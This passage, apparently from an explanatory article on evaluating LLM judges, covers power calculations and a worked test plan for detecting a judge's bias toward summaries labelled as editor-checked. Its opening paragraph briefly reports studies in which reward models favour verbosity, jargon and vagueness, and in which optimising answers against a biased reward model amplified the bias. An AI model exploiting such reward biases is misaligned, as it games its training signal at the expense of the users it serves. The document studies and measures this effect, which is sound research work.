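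Reward models pick up features like this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied features such as verbosity, jargon and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of 0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's preferences. In a constructed case, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that optimizing answers against a reward model trained on biased preferences amplified the bias.

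### How many cases does a test need?

Wide gaps matter for some uses, but measuring a bias there is expensive. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose they judge one set of cases without the cue and a separate set with it, and get accuracies of p₁ and p₂. The number of cases needed in each set, or arm, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

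The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets hold the random variance of the two accuracies.

The formula gives about 190 cases per arm to detect a drop in accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. The same shift in log-odds from 98.5% lowers accuracy only to 97.0%, and detecting it takes about 1,530 cases per arm. The variance is seven times smaller near 100%, which reduces the number of cases needed, but the squared difference in accuracy is 59 times smaller, which increases it by more.

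The formula assumes that the arms are independent, but most tests judge the same cases with and without the cue, which removes the differences in difficulty between cases. If every change goes from right to wrong, six changes are enough for significance, because six coin tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time. Having an 80% chance of seeing at least six changes takes roughly 70 cases at the narrow gap and 530 at the wide one. The test needs more cases if the judge also changes its verdicts at random. The formula for independent arms is then a cautious starting point, and a pilot run can replace its estimate.

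Ties require the fewest choices to test, because the share of choices an unbiased judge would give each option is already known, so the test needs no cue-free arm. Detecting a pull of 0.71 takes about 65 independent choices.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a news company wants to know whether a judge favors summaries labeled "checked by our editors". The experimenters plant errors in copies of accurate summaries, as in the invented staircase, but here every error is a wrong date. In a pilot without the label, the judge's estimated JND is 2.5 errors, which means a sensitivity of 0.44 per error.

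The table shows what to expect if the label has a constant pull of 0.71 and is on the worse summary.

| Gap in errors | Accuracy without the label | Accuracy with the label | Added loss per choice, in errors | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 61% | 43% | 0.18 | 200 |
| 2 | 71% | 54% | 0.33 | 200 |
| 3 | 79% | 65% | 0.42 | 200 |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.42 | 200 |
| 10 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 0.12 | 300 |

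(In the top row, "accuracy" is the share of choices that go to the summary without the label.)

Testing at zero gap measures the label's effect directly, because the two summaries are identical apart from the label, so neither errors nor style can explain a preference. When neither summary has the label, any preference must come from position or chance.

With gaps from one to five errors, we can measure how the label trades off against quality. We can find the parity point, which should be at 1.6 errors, and check whether the label makes the judge less sensitive. We can also check whether the label's pull fades as the gap grows. At five errors, accuracy with the label should be about 82% if the pull is constant and close to 90% if it has faded, and 200 stories are enough to detect that difference.

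A gap of ten errors is too wide for measuring the label's pull precisely, but it is useful for checking that the judge understands the task and that the label rarely makes it choose a terrible summary. If the label causes no new wrong choices in 300 stories, the true rate is probably below 1%. The judge has a bigger problem than bias if it often chooses wrongly at this gap without any label.

The experimenters test each story with no label, with the label on the worse summary and with the label on the better one, showing the summaries in both orders each time. They run every prompt twice, because in Yorke's study the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the instructions. That makes 12 prompts per story and 15,600 in total. If running that many costs too much, using fewer stories at each gap is better than dropping the intermediate gaps.

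The results should include:

- the share of choices at every gap, separately for each order and each position of the label, with confidence intervals that treat stories rather than prompts as the independent cases
- the pull and the sensitivity with and without the label, and the parity point in errors
- how often an unchanged rerun gave a different verdict
- the expected loss, with the source of the gap frequencies.

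The last item requires data from the company's own work. Suppose 30% of its real choices have a gap of zero, 30% a gap of one, 20% two, 10% three, 8% five and 2% ten. If the worse summary always carried the label, the bias would add about 0.2 factual errors per published summary. Choices with a gap of zero would contribute nothing to that total, and those with a gap of ten only about 1%.
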